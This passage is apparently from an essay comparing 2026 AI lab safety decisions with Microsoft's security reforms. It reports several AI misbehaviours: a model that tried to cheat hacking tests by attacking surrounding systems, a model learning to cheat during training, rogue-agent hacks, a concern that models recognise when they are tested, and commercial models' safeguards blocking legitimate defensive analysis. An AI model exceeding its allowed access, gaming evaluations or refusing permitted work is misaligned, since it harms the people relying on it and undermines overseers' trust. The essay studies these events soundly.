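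OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is harder to reconcile with the prediction. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the model's development because it might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic was preparing new models at the time and released two on 1 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and released it to selected organisations by 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. That release came less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

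OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in that time the company trained the model to refuse 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task. It expected these protections to block some legitimate work at first and planned to loosen them later. Windows Server 2003 had followed a similar principle by keeping its riskier features off until somebody needed them.

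OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, a problem Bengio and colleagues had raised.

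Developers don't always give up sales when they keep a model unreleased. Anthropic said in August that it was using an internal "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work and had no plan to release it. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping a model internal also leaves some risk, since the Hugging Face breach began inside a company.

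On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and did not disclose the algorithms or their methods. A method of attack can't be recalled once it is published, and other organisations would have to replace the cryptography. The companies gave up little commercially, because the secrecy did not delay a product, but it suggests that they distinguish between mistakes they can and can't repair.

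Published weights would be a better test of that distinction, but neither company has published them for the models in these cases. The Hugging Face breach complicates the question, because published weights also helped the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. Nobody can recall or restrict such a model, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers.

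### Did change wait for visible harm?

OpenAI's behaviour in June and July fits the third prediction well. It carried on despite warnings from its own staff and monitoring tool. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays probably cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure for them.

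After its own incidents, Anthropic also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with Anthropic's own pause, which covered only some kinds of training.

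OpenAI said that its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach, and the Astra delay partly supports this. OpenAI wrote the rule behind the delay in 2023, when the abilities it covers were hypothetical, and Astra had no part in the breach. But the delay came 17 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, and the company might have interpreted the rule less strictly a month earlier. A similar decision in a year without such a breach would be better evidence.

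Anthropic's actions in April are the best evidence against the prediction. It withheld Mythos Preview, froze its practice tasks and moved engineers to security before any known incident had embarrassed it. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat, but this is weaker evidence because the loss was small and a model that cheats is also a worse product. Anthropic explained the April work partly by saying that well-resourced attackers would want to steal Mythos. It was therefore acting on a loss it could foresee, whereas Microsoft waited until customers had complained. The prediction should probably be weakened to allow that companies may act before harm happens if they expect to bear much of it.

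In late July, after the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. They said that competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing down alone (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In June, before the breach, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause.

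Within weeks of the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some work without any such system. Both companies could evidently manage short pauses, at least when their main rival was also pausing. Neither pause tested what would happen if one company stopped for six months while the other continued. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but said the industry still needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

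### Have safety rules weakened under competition?

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements, possibly weakening them, if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

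A company that follows this clause would act like each firm in the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to ship early. It could reason that once a rival has released a dangerous model, holding back prevents less harm but loses just as much business. The conditions limit how far it could go, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. In August 2026, however, OpenAI applied stricter protections to Astra than to any earlier model.

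Anthropic made a larger change. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also set safety goals that were not "hard commitments" but that Anthropic would publicly grade itself against.

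Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about AI safety.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

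An executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's published reasons are better than this remark suggests, because a promise that nobody can keep offers little protection. But none of those reasons was that the danger had turned out to be smaller. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". This supports the fourth prediction, though there is no sign that a particular rival's release prompted the change.

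According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics said that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth much. But the new policy added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May. Six months after dropping its promise to pause, it paused some training anyway, so the practical effect of the change is still unclear.

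Developers can also easily skip voluntary outside tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* added that OpenAI had let the institute test Astra. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision and that some people saw it as falling into line with the Trump administration. If they are right, politics explains the decision better than competition does.

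The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders have little to go on except the newspaper's sources and the company's word.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule resembles the required development steps that outlasted Gates's order at Microsoft. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In June, the staff on call were free to let the test continue. A rule that makes pausing the default is harder to neglect, as long as managers don't change what counts as a serious alert.

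OpenAI also proposed in September that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called its proposals initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to formalize them. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of these measures are a few months old, whereas Microsoft's reforms had been in place for about twelve years before the cloud race tested them.

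### Are these the pressures that moved Microsoft?

Microsoft faced pressure mainly from customers, whereas AI companies face more from their own staff. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

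More departures followed in the autumn. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported in September that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Its summer pauses support the claim that it slowed down, but they came after the breach.

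Microsoft's security specialists had pressed for changes for years with little success. AI researchers may have more influence, because companies compete to hire them and a departing researcher can take valuable knowledge to a rival. But when employees who care about safety leave, the company loses some of the people most likely to object next time.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

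Gartner's 2001 advice about Microsoft's web server directly threatened the company's sales. Most signers of the November statement, however, were criticising a danger to the public, and customers who are happy with Claude have no strong reason of their own to leave. Nolan reported that the companies worried instead that slowing down too much would lead customers to switch to a more capable rival. Investors may matter more, because both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and a serious accident could reduce the price.

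The law is moving faster than it did for the early web firms. Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. The Paypers, a trade publication, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe their main duties:

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
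| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Like the breach-notification laws, these laws make companies disclose failures. They also send reports to the government, which Kesari found mattered more than telling customers. The duty to publish a framework has already had some effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet California's law and the European Union's rules, though OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework went beyond what the law required.

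The fines are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would take at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. OpenAI probably spent at least four times the maximum fine on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A company that ignored the law would risk more from publicity and other legal action. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

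Illinois's audits could do more because they would give outsiders a regular way to check the companies' claims about themselves. As with the Common Criteria, the audits' value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.
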